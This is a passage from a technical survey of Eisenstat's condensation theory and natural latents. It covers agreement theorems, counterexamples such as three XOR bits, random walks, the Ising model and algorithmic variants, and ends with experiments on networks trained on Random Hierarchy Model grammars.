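For example, we could store the topic for all three tokens and also store each token in full. The simple score of tokens 1 and 2 would be 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 bits. But someone who already knows that the topic is animals needs only 1 more bit to distinguish cat from dog, so the conditioned score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits.

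The conditioned score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the variables in S. The latents we read determine those variables, so the latents' joint entropy is at least as high. If we decode the latents one by one, broadest first, each adds at most its term in the conditioned score to that entropy, because by then we know all the latents above it and perhaps some others. A latent variable model is a perfect condensation if its conditioned score equals the joint entropy of the variables in S for every S. It is simply perfect if its simple score does too.

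### What a perfect condensation requires

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) splits the excess, the conditioned score minus the joint entropy, into two nonnegative parts. The first is the remaining uncertainty about the latents we read, given the variables in S. The second is the approximation error of a Bayes net over those latents, in which each latent has an arrow to every latent whose contribution set is a strict subset of its own.

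A perfect condensation must make both parts zero for every question, including questions about a single variable. This leads to Eisenstat's two conditions, which *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* describes as necessary and sufficient:

- We can recover each latent from any single observed variable in its contribution set.
- The latents satisfy the Bayes net ordered by inclusion. In other words, once we know all the latents above a given latent, it is independent of everything else except the latents below it.

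The tokens meet both conditions. The word "cat" reveals the topic as well as the private bit, and the three private bits are independent of one another given the topic.

Eisenstat lets latents include randomness that the observed variables don't determine, which Demski takes to mean that new concepts needn't be definable in terms of old ones. A perfect condensation has no such randomness, because each observed variable must determine every latent that contributes to it. Demski compares the latents to the mechanism of a machine that we can examine only from outside. In a perfect condensation, we posit only the hidden states we need to explain the machine's behaviour.

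Recovery from a single variable is a strong requirement. Suppose the topics are now animals, with the words "cat" and "bat", and sports equipment, with "ball" and "bat". The word "bat" appears under both topics, so it doesn't reveal which one the coin picked. If we store the topic once for all three tokens, we use 0.5 bits more than the minimum to answer a question about one token, 0.25 bits more for two tokens and 0.125 bits more for all three. If we store the tokens separately, the excess is 0, 0.25 and 0.625 bits, respectively.

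Neither arrangement is best for every question. Storing the tokens separately is better for someone who usually asks about one token, while storing the topic is better if they usually ask about all three. Demski notes that under Eisenstat's best-case assumption the questions' probabilities don't matter, because a perfect condensation is best for all of them. A single ambiguous word is enough to break this assumption, and then the probabilities do matter.

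Gillen and Chiang give a larger example that comes closer to working. They generate 36 points in a plane, in four clusters. The clusters form two pairs, with the two centres in each pair fairly close together, and all four clusters have roughly the same shape. They then compare several models of the same data:

- A model that produces the points in order, each from all the earlier ones, has a perfect score for a question about the first point. To answer a question about the last point, we would have to read everything.
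- A model that turns one random vector into all 36 points at once does well only on the question about all 36.
- A model with separate latents for the common shape, the centre of each pair, the centre of each cluster and the remaining details of each point has a much better score on most questions.

The third model's excess comes from the uncertainty about the shape and the centres that remains after we have seen the points in question. Clusters suit condensation better than a coin's bias does because a single point locates the centre of its cluster fairly accurately.

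Such a model fixes its contribution sets in advance. That suits data where we know which points belong to which cluster, but a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph. If the observed variables are image patches, a latent for the dog's colour has to contribute to every patch the dog might occupy, even though most patches in any particular photograph contain no information about it.

### How far two condensations must agree

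Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observed variables. Eisenstat proved that, for any set A of these variables, Alice's latents for A and its supersets together determine Bob's latents for A and its supersets, and vice versa.

The words "together with" are necessary. In the token example, Alice's private bit for token 1 could be 0 for cat or hammer and 1 for dog or saw, while Bob's could be 0 for cat or saw and 1 for dog or hammer. Both choices are simply perfect, and nothing in the data favours pairing a cat with a hammer over pairing it with a saw. Alice's bit carries no information about Bob's, but given the topic, each determines the other. The topic itself has no latents above it, so Alice and Bob must have the same topic latent, up to relabelling.

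We can prove this with the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Suppose A consists of variables 1 and 2, and let Z be Bob's latent for A along with all his latents above it. Because Bob's condensation is perfect, we can recover Z from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Alice's latents that contribute to X₁ determine X₁, so they determine Z. Her latents that contribute to X₂ also determine Z. By the Bayes net condition, these two groups are independent given the latents they share, which are those that contribute to both variables. The shared latents are therefore a mediator between the groups, and Z is redundant across them, so the shared latents determine Z. For a larger set A, we repeat the argument, adding one variable at a time.

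Few condensations of real data will be perfect. Eisenstat's objectivity theorem extends the result to imperfect ones, and also gives us some freedom in choosing which latents to compare. As *Research directions in condensation* explains, we use sets of observed variables to exclude the latents we don't want. Suppose we want to recover Z, which is now any latent in Alice's model, from Bob's latents. We pick groups of observed variables S₁, …, Sₖ, and let W be all of Bob's latents whose contribution sets overlap every one of the groups. Then

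H(Z|W) ≤ H(Z|S₁) + … + H(Z|Sₖ) + M

where M is the sum of k − 1 conditional mutual informations between groups of Bob's latents. M is zero if Bob's latents satisfy the Bayes net ordered by inclusion. The other terms measure how well we can recover Alice's latent from each group of variables, so we no longer need to recover it from every variable individually.

Alice's dice illustrate why this freedom is useful. Suppose she rolls her die 1,000 times and treats every roll as an observed variable. One roll leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which die she drew, so her condensation is far from perfect. But fifty rolls leave only 0.0003 bits. If we divide the rolls into twenty groups of fifty, and Bob's latents satisfy the Bayes net condition, the theorem limits the uncertainty about the die to 20 × 0.0003 = 0.006 bits. Bob's latents that contribute to all twenty groups must therefore contain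 the identity of the die.

More groups would narrow the search in Bob's model, because fewer latents overlap all of them. But each group would be smaller and give less information. With a hundred groups of ten, each leaves about 0.16 bits of uncertainty, so the limit is 16 bits, which is useless.

The term M is also needed, because Bob could store the 1,000 rolls as 1,000 separate latents. He would then have no latent that overlaps more than one group, and nothing from which we could recover the die. His latents would violate the Bayes net condition, because the rolls are dependent and no higher latent explains the dependence. Even with only two groups of 500, M would be about 1 bit, which equals the initial uncertainty about the die.

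If both condensations have an excess of at most ε bits on every question, we can use single variables as the groups. A contribution set of k variables then gives k recovery terms and k − 1 terms in M, each at most ε, so the limit is (2k − 1)ε. This is 5ε for the topic of three tokens but 1,999ε for a concept that contributes to a thousand variables, so a small excess on each question doesn't guarantee much agreement about broad concepts. Larger groups reduce the number of terms, but W may then also include some of Bob's neighbouring latents. Gillen and Chiang regard this as reasonable, because in an imperfect condensation some of a concept's information may have leaked into its neighbours. Eisenstat has since proposed weaker conditions that use the freedom to choose groups more systematically.

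### Three bits with no perfect condensation

Some variables have no perfect condensation. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each variable has an entropy of 1 bit. Any two are independent and together determine the third, so the joint entropy is 2 bits for any two and for all three.

Let c(A) be the amount that Λ(A) adds to the conditioned score of any question that requires us to read it. In a perfect condensation, these amounts must add up to the joint entropy for every question:

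- A question about all three bits requires us to read every latent, so all seven amounts add up to 2.
- A question about bits 1 and 2 leaves out only the latent private to bit 3, and must also cost 2. So c(3) = 0, and by the same reasoning c(1) = c(2) = 0.
- A question about bit 3 alone leaves out c(1), c(2) and c(1,2), and must cost 1. So c(1,2) = 1, and similarly c(1,3) = c(2,3) = 1.

The three latents for pairs already add up to 3 bits. For the total to be 2, the latent for all three would need c(1,2,3) = −1. A latent's entropy can't be negative, so there is no perfect condensation.

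The quantity that equals −1 is the interaction information of the three bits. Demski's basic reason why perfect condensation can fail is that interaction information can be negative. With the signs used here, it is the information that two of the variables share, minus the information they share once we know the third. The first two bits share nothing until we know the third bit, and then each determines the other.

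We can't get close to a perfect condensation either. The same equations imply that the excesses for the seven questions must add up to at least 1 bit, whichever latents we choose. If we store the three bits separately, we use 1 bit more than necessary on the question about all three. We could instead store only X₁, which contributes to bits 1 and 3, and X₂, which contributes to bits 2 and 3. That is ideal for every question except the one about bit 3 alone, which then takes 2 bits instead of 1.

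Another learner could instead treat bit 1 as the derived one, and store X₂ for bits 1 and 2 and X₃ for bits 1 and 3. Both learners waste the same amount in total, but the latent shared by bits 1 and 3 is X₁ for the first learner and X₃ for the second, and X₁ and X₃ are independent.

The same problem arises outside artificial puzzles. Suppose the current through a resistor and its resistance vary independently. Learning the voltage makes them dependent, because the voltage is their product. The interaction information of the three quantities in Ohm's law is therefore negative, and they have no perfect condensation. People handle such cases easily by treating two of the quantities as basic and calculating the third. Which two they choose depends on what they want to know.

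Variables can lack a perfect condensation even without negative interaction information, which can't arise with only two observed variables. For example, the two bits that agree 90% of the time have no perfect condensation, for the same reason that they have no exact natural latent.

### Demski's objections to the cost model

Demski welcomes condensation as the first real progress towards a general theory of data structures, which he once imagined as a counterpart to the general theory of algorithms. But he has several doubts about condensation.

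One problem is that the theory ignores computation. It counts the length of the text a clerk reads but not the work of deciphering it, so a short notebook scores well even if it takes a thousand years to decipher. Jenner and colleagues had raised the same problem with Wentworth's earlier definitions. Demski sees counting the text retrieved as one step towards modelling how minds use information, but thinks it may not be enough.

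He also finds the retrieval rule artificial. Nothing obvious justifies asking several questions at once and fetching every notebook with a matching tag, except that these assumptions lead to good theorems. We could treat "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" as one complex question, and replace the tags with instructions for what the clerk should fetch. But that much freedom makes the problem trivial, because we could prepare a separate compressed answer to every combination of questions. For the three tokens, this would take seven files, each as short as possible but totaling 19 bits, compared with 4 bits if we store the topic once.

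Demski therefore suggests penalizing storage use as well. If only storage matters, we should compress everything together, and if only retrieval matters, we should compress every answer separately. When both matter, something like shared concepts might appear without any need for tags. This seems a more natural foundation because brains and computers have limited storage, but he offers it only as a research direction and gives no theorem.

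One reader replied that some existing systems already resemble the tagged notebooks, since developers often give a language model an external memory of documents with tags or summaries. The reader thought condensation could help design these memories or explain why a model retrieves particular documents. The resemblance is a good reason to apply the theory to such systems, but it doesn't show that a brain or a trained network retrieves information by the same rule.

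Another reader worried that the best arrangement might be one notebook per question, and a third claimed that this is always perfect. The token example shows that it isn't always perfect, because separate storage uses 4 bits for a question about two tokens that together contain 3 bits. Demski answered the worry by saying that the best condensation typically consists of the latents one would want to write down anyway, and he recommended working through examples to see this. He also thinks many more examples are needed to check it.

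His remaining objection is that the scores are less realistic than Shannon's entropy. A flip of a heavily biased coin contains much less than 1 bit of information, but we need a full bit to write it down. Compression avoids this waste by encoding many flips together. Condensation can't always do so, because anyone who asked about a single flip would then have to read the code for all of them. The score is therefore a lower limit on how much we have to read, and sometimes no set of notebooks can reach it.

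The problem is worse in the algorithmic version of condensation, where the observed variables are strings. If each string is a single coin flip, encoding it takes 1 bit whether or not we know the bias, so a latent for the bias has no advantage. Combining many flips into each string would restore the advantage, but Demski dislikes this because it brings back the lumping that condensation was meant to avoid.

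*Condensation and relevance* suggests allowing symbols of different lengths. If half of all days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, we can write them efficiently as 0, 10 and 11. If the three are equally common, no such code is efficient with ordinary bits. But we could imagine an alphabet with three symbols that each count as log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58. Each kind of weather would then have its own symbol of the right length. Demski wasn't sure how to work out the theory fully on this basis.

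Eisenstat's paper describes how to recognise a good condensation but gives no procedure for finding one. The number of possible contribution sets doubles with each additional observed variable, so fifty variables give about 10¹⁵. Some researchers have begun to apply the score to data, but they have to get candidate latents from elsewhere.

### Objective or intersubjective?

Eisenstat doesn't think there is one right set of concepts for a given part of the world, although the name "objectivity theorem" suggests there is. According to Demski, he finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests a universally correct way to represent things. He prefers to think of concepts as intersubjective, meaning that different agents' concepts can have much in common without any one representation being correct for everyone.

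Demski observes that the mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to relabelling. Gillen and Chiang still think "inter-subjective" is more accurate, because the result depends on the agents having similar observations and sharing other assumptions.

The agents must share the observed variables. Demski stresses that they need only agree that these variables exist, not on their values, and suggests starting with readings of scientific instruments. But the theorem compares two latent variable models of the same joint distribution, so the agents must also agree on the probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell's example of the line that may be broken is therefore a problem here too. Alice, who is almost sure that the line works, would store the million-bit message once, as information that contributes to both ends. Bob,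 who is almost sure that it is broken, would store two unrelated messages. Each would have a nearly perfect condensation of the distribution they expect.

Agents with the same probabilities and the same information may start from different variables. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and X₃ is their exclusive-or. Alice takes X₁ and X₂ as her observed variables, while Bob takes X₁ and X₃, so each can work out the other's variables exactly. Both have a perfect condensation, with a private latent for each observed variable, but Alice has no latent for X₃ and Bob has none for X₂. They can't settle the difference by pooling their variables, because X₁, X₂ and X₃ together have no perfect condensation.

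## 2026: joining the two theories and loosening their conditions

Eisenstat noted that condensation and natural latents have much the same purpose. Nobody had worked out how they are related mathematically until March 2026, when Gillen and Chiang showed that a good condensation contains many natural latents, and that we can turn any natural latent into a simple condensation.

### Finding natural latents in a condensation

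Gillen and Chiang proved that a latent variable model contains natural latents if its conditioned score is at most ε bits above the joint entropy on every question. For any set S of two or more observed variables, the bundle L of all latents that contribute to at least two of them is a natural latent over S with the weak form of redundancy. L mediates between the variables in S to within ε bits, and we can recover L to within ε bits from the variables in S even if any one of them is left out.

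To see why L mediates, consider how the model rebuilds each variable in S. It uses latents from L, plus some that contribute to no other member of S. The conditioned score counts all of these, so

score of S ≥ H(L) + Σ H(Xᵢ|L), summed over the variables in S

We also know that the score is at most H(S) + ε, and that H(S) can't be more than H(L) + H(S|L). Together these give

Σ H(Xᵢ|L) − H(S|L) ≤ ε

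The left-hand side is the mediation error of L.

To show redundancy, we leave out one member of S. Each latent in L contributes to at least two members, so it still contributes to at least one of the rest. Answering a question about the rest therefore requires reading all of L. The excess on that question includes any uncertainty about L that remains once we know the answer, so this uncertainty is at most ε.

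In the three-token example from *Elementary condensation*, L is the topic, whichever two or three tokens we choose.

The strong form of redundancy requires each variable in S to reveal the latent on its own. The latents that contribute to every member of S meet this requirement to within ε bits, because answering a question about any single member requires reading all of them. However, they may fail to mediate if other latents contribute to several, but not all, members of S. Suppose that these partial latents contain at most δ bits once we know the latents that contribute to all of S. Leaving them out then raises the mediation error by at most δ for each variable in S, so we get a strong natural latent when δ is small or zero. If S has only two members, there can be no such partial latents, so every pair of variables has a strong natural latent.

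Gillen and Chiang use an example of 36 points, in four clusters within two groups, to show that one system can have many natural latents. There are latents for the common shape, the group centres and the cluster centres. The table shows which of these the points in a chosen set share.

| Chosen points | Latents shared by at least two of them | Latents shared by all of them |
|---|---|---|
| all points in one cluster | shape, group centre, cluster centre | shape, group centre, cluster centre |
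| one point from each cluster in a group | shape, group centre | shape, group centre |
| all points in one group | shape, group centre, both cluster centres | shape, group centre |
| all 36 points | shape, both group centres, all four cluster centres | shape |

The lists match in the first two rows, so the latent is a strong natural latent. It is only a weak one in the last two, because we can't infer the centre of one cluster from a point in another.

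The same distinction helps with the concept "human", which was a problem when we wanted a single natural latent over everybody. Facts shared within one family, or by the speakers of one language, are like the cluster centres, and condensation gives them separate latents. What everybody shares is like the common shape. It isn't a natural latent over all people, because it doesn't mediate between members of the same family, but it could be one over a few people with no special ties to each other.

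The approximation can be poor for small sets of points. We can tell almost nothing about the clusters' shape from one point. If the shape is equally likely to be round, stretched along one diagonal or stretched along the other, this uncertainty alone adds nearly 1.6 bits to the excess on a question about one point. The weak version is less affected, because its proof uses only the questions about all of S and about all but one of its members, and we can tell much more about a cluster's shape from eight points than from one.

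### Building a condensation from a natural latent

The reverse construction starts with a natural latent Λ over the observed variables, with mediation and strong redundancy each holding to within ε bits. We let Λ contribute to every variable, store each variable Xᵢ in full as its own private latent, and leave all the other latents empty. The conditioned score charges for a private latent only what Λ doesn't already reveal about it. For any set S, the score is therefore

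H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ|Λ) ≤ H(Λ) + H(S|Λ) + ε = H(S) + H(Λ|S) + ε ≤ H(S) + 2ε

The first inequality uses mediation and the last uses redundancy, which is why the error doubles.

This construction needs the strong form of redundancy. For the 36 points, we could bundle the shape and all six centres into one weak natural latent. But if we then built a condensation from the bundle, we would have to read every centre to answer a question about a single point. Keeping the centres separate in the condensation preserves information about how they are organised that the bundle loses.

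Gillen and Chiang also showed that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensation. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an exact natural latent over the same variables. The construction gives each of them a perfect condensation in which the natural latent contributes to the full set of variables. The full set has no larger supersets, so by the theorem for condensation the two natural latents determine each other.

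Eisenstat's objectivity theorem covers the approximate case too. Let Z be Alice's latent, and use X₁ and X₂ as the two groups of observed variables. Suppose Bob's model has one latent that contributes to both variables, along with the two variables stored privately. The theorem then gives

H(Z|Bob's shared latent) ≤ r₁ + r₂ + m

where r₁ and r₂ are the redundancy errors of Alice's latent and m is the mediation error of Bob's. This is exactly the bound for natural latents. Bob's latent doesn't have to be redundant, so the theorem also covers the situation that most interested Wentworth and Lorell, in which Bob's latent mediates but may contain a great deal else.

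Condensation adds a weaker kind of agreement about the smaller pieces of a model. Alice's latent for one cluster need not match Bob's by itself, since hers might record the cluster's centre while his records its displacement from the centre of the group. But if we also know the group's centre, we can convert one latent into the other.

### Almost perfect condensation

All the guarantees about small questions depend on a single observed variable revealing a lot, and often it doesn't. Suppose we flip a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A thousand flips give about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, but one flip gives only about 0.28. If we store the bias to a precision of 4 bits, we have to read about 4.7 bits to learn the 1-bit result of one flip. By the standard of perfect condensation this is a bad model, even though the bias is the right concept for a long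 run of flips.

In mid-2026, Eisenstat proposed a weaker standard that he calls almost perfect condensation. It has three conditions, which depend on a number of latents n, a threshold d and an error ε:

- Size: the model has at most n latents.
- Reconstruction: if a set of observed variables includes more than d of those that a latent contributes to, it determines that latent and all the latents above it to within ε bits.
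- Markov: take any two collections of latents, each of which includes every latent above any of its members. Given the latents that the collections have in common, they share at most ε bits.

The Markov condition is an approximate form of the Bayes net condition for perfect condensation. The main change is in reconstruction, where the threshold d lets us ignore questions about too few variables. With d = 0, we would again have to recover the latent from any single variable it contributes to.

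Eisenstat compares two such models by using the fact that the objectivity theorem lets us choose groups of observed variables. Suppose Alice has a latent with contribution set A, and we want to show that it can be recovered without one of Bob's latents, which has contribution set B. We take all the observed variables outside B as one group. Bob's latent contributes to none of them, so it isn't among the latents used in the theorem to recover Alice's. This works if more than d of the variables in A are outside B, because those variables determine Alice's latent to within ε bits.

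We repeat this for each of Bob's latents that we want to exclude. There are at most n of them, so the total error comes from at most n reconstruction errors and n − 1 errors from the Markov condition. Bob's remaining latents therefore determine Alice's to within (2n − 1)ε bits. The only latents we can't exclude are those that contribute to all but at most d of the variables in A.

It would be simplest if only one of Bob's latents remained. Eisenstat calls a condensation well-separated if, for any two of its contribution sets, at least one contains more than d variables that the other lacks. (The rule doesn't have to hold between two private latents, which contribute to one variable each.) He expects three kinds of agreement:

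- If Alice's and Bob's condensations are both well-separated, their latents match one to one.
- If only Alice's is well-separated, we can sort Bob's latents into sets that match her latents one to one.
- If neither is, a small set of Bob's latents determines each of Alice's, and vice versa.

Eisenstat writes that he can prove theorems like these, but he has not published exact statements or proofs. He did prove the objectivity theorem in his 2025 paper, and Gillen and Chiang published proofs of their results. The bound above follows directly from the objectivity theorem. The one-to-one matching is less certain. One researcher who tried to work through an algorithmic version suspected that it needed another assumption, such as that every latent is necessary.

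An example suggests that it does. Suppose Alice's model of 1,000 rolls has a latent for the identity of the die, and she adds an exact copy of it that contributes only to the first 500 rolls. The copy adds no information, so her model still meets the reconstruction and Markov conditions. The contribution sets of the two latents differ by 500 variables. But if Bob has just one latent for the die, his model has no latent left to match her copy.

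### An example with sums of dice

Eisenstat illustrates his definition with many biased dice, drawn independently from a bag. Each observed variable is the sum of rolls of a few dice, and each die has a latent that records its bias. Each sum also has a private latent that stores its value.

For example, take ten dice, roll each of the 45 possible pairs 100 times, and record only the totals. That gives 4,500 observed variables. Each die contributes to 900 of them, and any two dice have 100 in common. One total gives little information about either die, so this can't be a perfect condensation.

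In this example, the threshold d has to be well above 100, because the 100 totals from one pair might tell us which two kinds of dice are in it, but not which die is which. With d = 400, any question that passes includes totals that pair the die with at least five others, which should usually be enough to identify it. For any two dice, each contribution set contains 800 totals that the other lacks, so the dice are also well-separated.

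If two dice were nearly always rolled together, both steps would fail. We couldn't tell which bias belonged to which die, and their contribution sets would be almost the same. Eisenstat therefore asks for many more observations than dice, only a few dice in each sum, and pairings that are spread fairly evenly. He considers the example rather artificial and would like better ones. He also thinks the definition contains several somewhat arbitrary choices, such as using the same ε for every error.

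### What happens to the score

Eisenstat asked whether the new conditions, which don't involve the conditioned score, could be connected to it. A later result, published with a proof, connects them by bounding the two parts of the score's excess, which are the uncertainty about the latents and the error of the Bayes net.

If the excess is at most ε on every question, the reconstruction condition holds to within ε bits even with d = 0, and so does the Markov condition. A low conditioned score is therefore a stronger requirement than almost perfect condensation, except that it doesn't limit the number of latents.

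In the other direction, suppose that answering a question requires reading k latents and that the Markov condition holds to within ε bits. Suppose also that the answer determines each of the narrowest latents we read, along with the latents above it, to within ε bits. If we build up the Bayes net one latent at a time, each latent after the broadest adds at most ε to the net's error. Uncertainty about the latents adds at most ε for each of the narrowest ones, of which there are at most k, so the total excess is at most (2k − 1)ε.

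Almost perfect condensation guarantees the second assumption only if, for each of the narrowest latents, the question includes more than d of the variables that latent contributes to. A private latent contributes to only one variable, so it cannot meet this condition when d is 1 or more, and we must check it separately.

This is easy for Alice's 1,000 rolls because each private latent is just the roll. The Bayes net is exact, so the whole excess is our remaining uncertainty about which die she drew. This uncertainty is large for a question about one roll and negligible for a question about fifty. The model still counts as an almost perfect condensation because the definition excludes questions about too few rolls. We could also change the score to match, by subtracting the uncertainty about any latent for which the question includes too few variables. The conditions for almost perfect condensation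 would then imply a low score.

### Trees, random walks and magnets

Counting variables is a crude way to measure how much they reveal about a latent. Suppose the latent is the approximate shape of a coloured region, and each observed variable is the colour at one point. A hundred points scattered over the region would give a good idea of its shape, but a hundred crowded into one corner wouldn't.

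Eisenstat therefore suggests a more general definition that replaces the count with a relation between sets of variables. For the coloured region, we could require reconstruction only from samples that have a point within some fixed distance of every point in the region. Other data may need other relations. For example, if we measure many properties of many experimental subjects, the observed variables form a table, and it matters how a sample is spread over the rows and columns.

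The same kind of agreement theorem should hold for any such relation. But Alice and Bob now also have to share the relation, and Eisenstat would like the relation itself to be approximately unique. He also has some reasons to doubt that the colours in a realistic visual scene have an almost perfect condensation, even in this more general sense.

One difficulty arises when we want one latent for a tree's approximate position and orientation, and narrower latents for its branches. Suppose the tree covers 10,000 pixels and a large branch covers 3,000 of them. To show that we can recover Alice's tree latent without Bob's branch latent, we have to recover it from the other 7,000 pixels, so d must be below 7,000. But if we can't see the branch, we may not know the tree's overall shape well. In that case the reconstruction condition can hold only if d is at least 7,000, so no threshold works.

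A twig that covers 50 pixels causes no such trouble. The conditions suit data in which the concepts come in clearly different sizes, but branches come in every size between a tree and its twigs. For the large branch, we can at best hope that Bob's tree and branch latents together determine Alice's tree latent.

Eisenstat's simplest example of this uses a random walk, which starts at a fixed position and moves up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. The observed variables are the positions after each step. To build a condensation, we cut the walk near the middle and use the position at the cut as the latent for the whole walk. We then cut each half the same way, and continue until we reach single steps. Once we know the position at a cut, the steps before it give no further information about the steps after it, so the Markov condition holds exactly wherever we make the cuts.

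This is a problem because two learners have no reason to cut at the same places. Suppose the walk has 1,000 steps, and Alice first cuts at step 500 and Bob at step 520. Alice's broadest latent, the position at step 500, has an entropy of about 5.5 bits. Given Bob's broadest latent, the position at step 520, about 3.2 bits of that uncertainty remain. If Bob also has narrower latents for the positions at steps 488 and 504, they reduce the uncertainty to about 1.8 bits, and none of his latents from outside steps 488 to 504 can reduce it further.

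Here, a few of Bob's latents approximately determine each of Alice's, but there is no matching between individual latents. The error depends on how far down Bob's model we look. This kind of agreement resembles what Eisenstat expects between condensations that aren't well-separated. He doesn't know whether it is the most we can prove about the random walk, or whether it extends to other models, such as those whose latents are averages over stretches of the walk.

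His hardest test case is the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of arrows. Each arrow points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. At high temperatures the arrows are mostly disordered, and at low temperatures most of them agree. Near the critical temperature between the two, large regions of aligned arrows contain smaller islands that point the opposite way, and those contain smaller islands again. The pattern looks much the same at every scale, so we can't find a gap in size that separates one latent from the next.

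Physicists deal with this by renormalisation, which replaces the arrows with coarser variables. For example, we can divide the grid into blocks of nine arrows, record the majority direction in each block, and then do the same to the blocks. These coarse variables closely resemble latents with increasingly large contribution sets. But someone else might start the blocks one arrow further to the right, or take averages instead of majorities. Eisenstat wants to know what the objectivity theorem implies about how two such schemes are related, and so far there is no answer.

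An answer of "very little" would matter a good deal, because physicists who use different schemes reach the same conclusions about magnets. A theory of shared concepts should be able to explain what their variables have in common.

### Condensing strings instead of random variables

Like natural latents, condensation has an algorithmic (Kolmogorov) version for strings, which doesn't require Alice and Bob to share a probability distribution. It also suits data we have only one copy of, such as a photograph or the results of one experiment.

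*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a simple form of Condensation. The model is a main program with access to a list of other strings, and it has to print every observation along with its location. For a picture, an observation is a pixel's colour and the location is its coordinates. To score a question about some of the pixels, we delete as many strings as we can while the program still prints those pixels correctly, then add up the lengths of the remaining strings. The program may print wrong colours elsewhere. Printing the locations helps it keep track of which pixel it is on when most of its strings are missing.

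Suppose the picture shows two red squares on a black background. We want the list to contain one string that describes red squares in general and one for each particular square, while the main program handles the background and combines the parts. Suppose the main program takes 200 bits, the general description 100 and each particular square 20. Answering a question about one pixel in a square then takes 320 bits, far more than one pixel contains. Answering a question about the whole square also takes 320 bits, but that is close to the minimum, and the entire picture takes only 340. As with the coin's bias, the model does badly on the smallest questions and well on larger ones.

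We could hide information in the list itself by adding a spare bit to some of its strings, so that their positions in the list carry a message the score doesn't count. The proposal therefore counts everything needed to manage the list, including the length of each string, as part of the main program.

The problem that Demski raised about single coin flips also arises for a long string of random bits, 70% of them ones. A thousand such bits contain about 881 bits of information, but each one needs a private string of at least 1 bit, so a latent for the proportion of ones doesn't shorten the encoding.

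Eisenstat's solution, which is unpublished and may be unfinished, is to let the broadest latent supply a probability for each possible value of the other latents. A value with probability p then takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode, whatever the length of the string. Each 1 takes about 0.51 bits and each 0 about 1.74, so 700 ones and 300 zeros take 881 bits, the correct total. But this makes it harder to see from an example which set of programs would score well. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* keeps the simpler version for most purposes, because useful concepts usually take up far more than one bit.

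Almost perfect condensation also has an algorithmic form, which requires that we can recover a latent from any large enough fraction of the observations it contributes to, given the latents above it. Comparing two models takes more care than with random variables, because a program missing some of its strings may print nonsense. The model must therefore also print which observations each latent contributes to, and must overestimate that set when a latent is missing. We can then discard every observation that the missing latents might have affected. If the latents are well separated, enough reliable observations remain to reconstruct the other learner's latent.

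The published proof of this covers only two cases in a small example. Each step of the argument adds an error that grows with the logarithm of the strings' lengths. A reader suggested defining the complexity of y given x as K(x, y) − K(x), which would tighten the bound by letting us add the logarithmic error only once, at the end. The general theorem for strings still lacks a published proof, as does the one-to-one matching for random variables.

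## 2023–2026: networks trained on data with known compositional structure

The theorems about natural latents and condensation compare idealised models, so we can't use them to determine which latents a trained neural network forms. The most direct way to find out is to generate data from latents we choose, train a network on the data alone, and look for the latents in its activations. Several groups have done this since 2023, mostly to study how networks learn. None of them measured mediation errors, redundancy errors or contribution sets, so any comparison with the theorems' conditions is an inference from how the data was generated, not an experimental result.

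### A grammar with synonyms

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates strings of symbols from the top down. It starts with a class label, comparable to the subject of a picture. A rule replaces the label with a few high-level symbols, further rules replace each of those with lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m interchangeable rules, and the groups of symbols they produce are called synonyms. The rules are drawn at random and then stay fixed. No two symbols can produce the same group, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from a string to its label.

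Here is a small instance with two levels and two rules per symbol:

| Symbol | Can become |
|---|---|
| class 1 | pq or qr |
| class 2 | qp or rr |
| p | ab or ca |
| q | bb or ac |
| r | cc or ba |

From class 1, we might choose pq, then ab for p and ac for q, which gives the string abac. If we swap ab for its synonym ca, we get caac, which is also in class 1. Each class has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strings.

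A learner who doesn't know the rules can find the synonyms by counting. Strings that begin with ab or ca always belong to class 1, those that begin with bb or ac belong to it half the time, and those that begin with cc or ba never do. Synonyms have the same frequencies because they come from the same hidden symbol. The learner can then replace each pair with its symbol and repeat the procedure on the shorter string.

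This makes a great difference in larger instances. With three levels, pairs at every step, and eight classes, eight symbols per level and eight rules per symbol, there are 8⁸ strings, or about 16.8 million. Networks with a single hidden layer, which Cagnetta and colleagues tested on two-level grammars, had to see a large fraction of all possible strings. Networks with more layers than the grammar has levels needed only about

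P* ≈ n × mᴸ

examples, where n is the number of classes. That is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 here, or one string in 4,096.

The formula gives the number of training examples at which counting starts to work. With v symbols per level, a given pair's frequency in a class typically differs from the average by a fraction of about √(mv/mᴸ). Among P training examples, about P/(nmv) belong to that class and have that pair in a given position, so chance alone makes the count vary by a fraction of about √(nmv/P). The two fractions are equal when P = n × mᴸ.

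Cagnetta and colleagues also built grammars in which every pair of symbols is equally common in all classes, so pair counts don't help predict the label. In the simplest such grammar, the label is the exclusive-or of all the bits in the string. Without these correlations between pairs and labels, even deep networks stayed close to random guessing after training on more than 90% of all strings, especially with more than two symbols per level, although the data was still hierarchical.

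To see what the successful networks had learned, the researchers replaced all the pairs at one level with random synonyms and measured how far each layer's activations moved, relative to the distance between the activations for two unrelated strings. With enough training data, exchanging the lowest-level synonyms had almost no effect on activations from the second layer onwards. Exchanging synonyms one level up had almost no effect from the third layer onwards, and so on. In effect, the deeper layers represented the hidden symbol and dropped the choice of synonym. These layers became insensitive to synonyms at about the same number of training examples as the networks needed to learn the task.

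### Hidden symbols that aren't natural latents

These networks recover the latents behind the data, but this doesn't imply that they learn natural latents, as the small instance shows. Suppose the observed variables are the left and right pairs of the string, which share 1 bit of information, and all 16 strings are equally likely. The errors, in bits, are as follows.

| Latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty given the left pair | Uncertainty given the right pair |
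|---|---|---|---|
| class label | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| left hidden symbol | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
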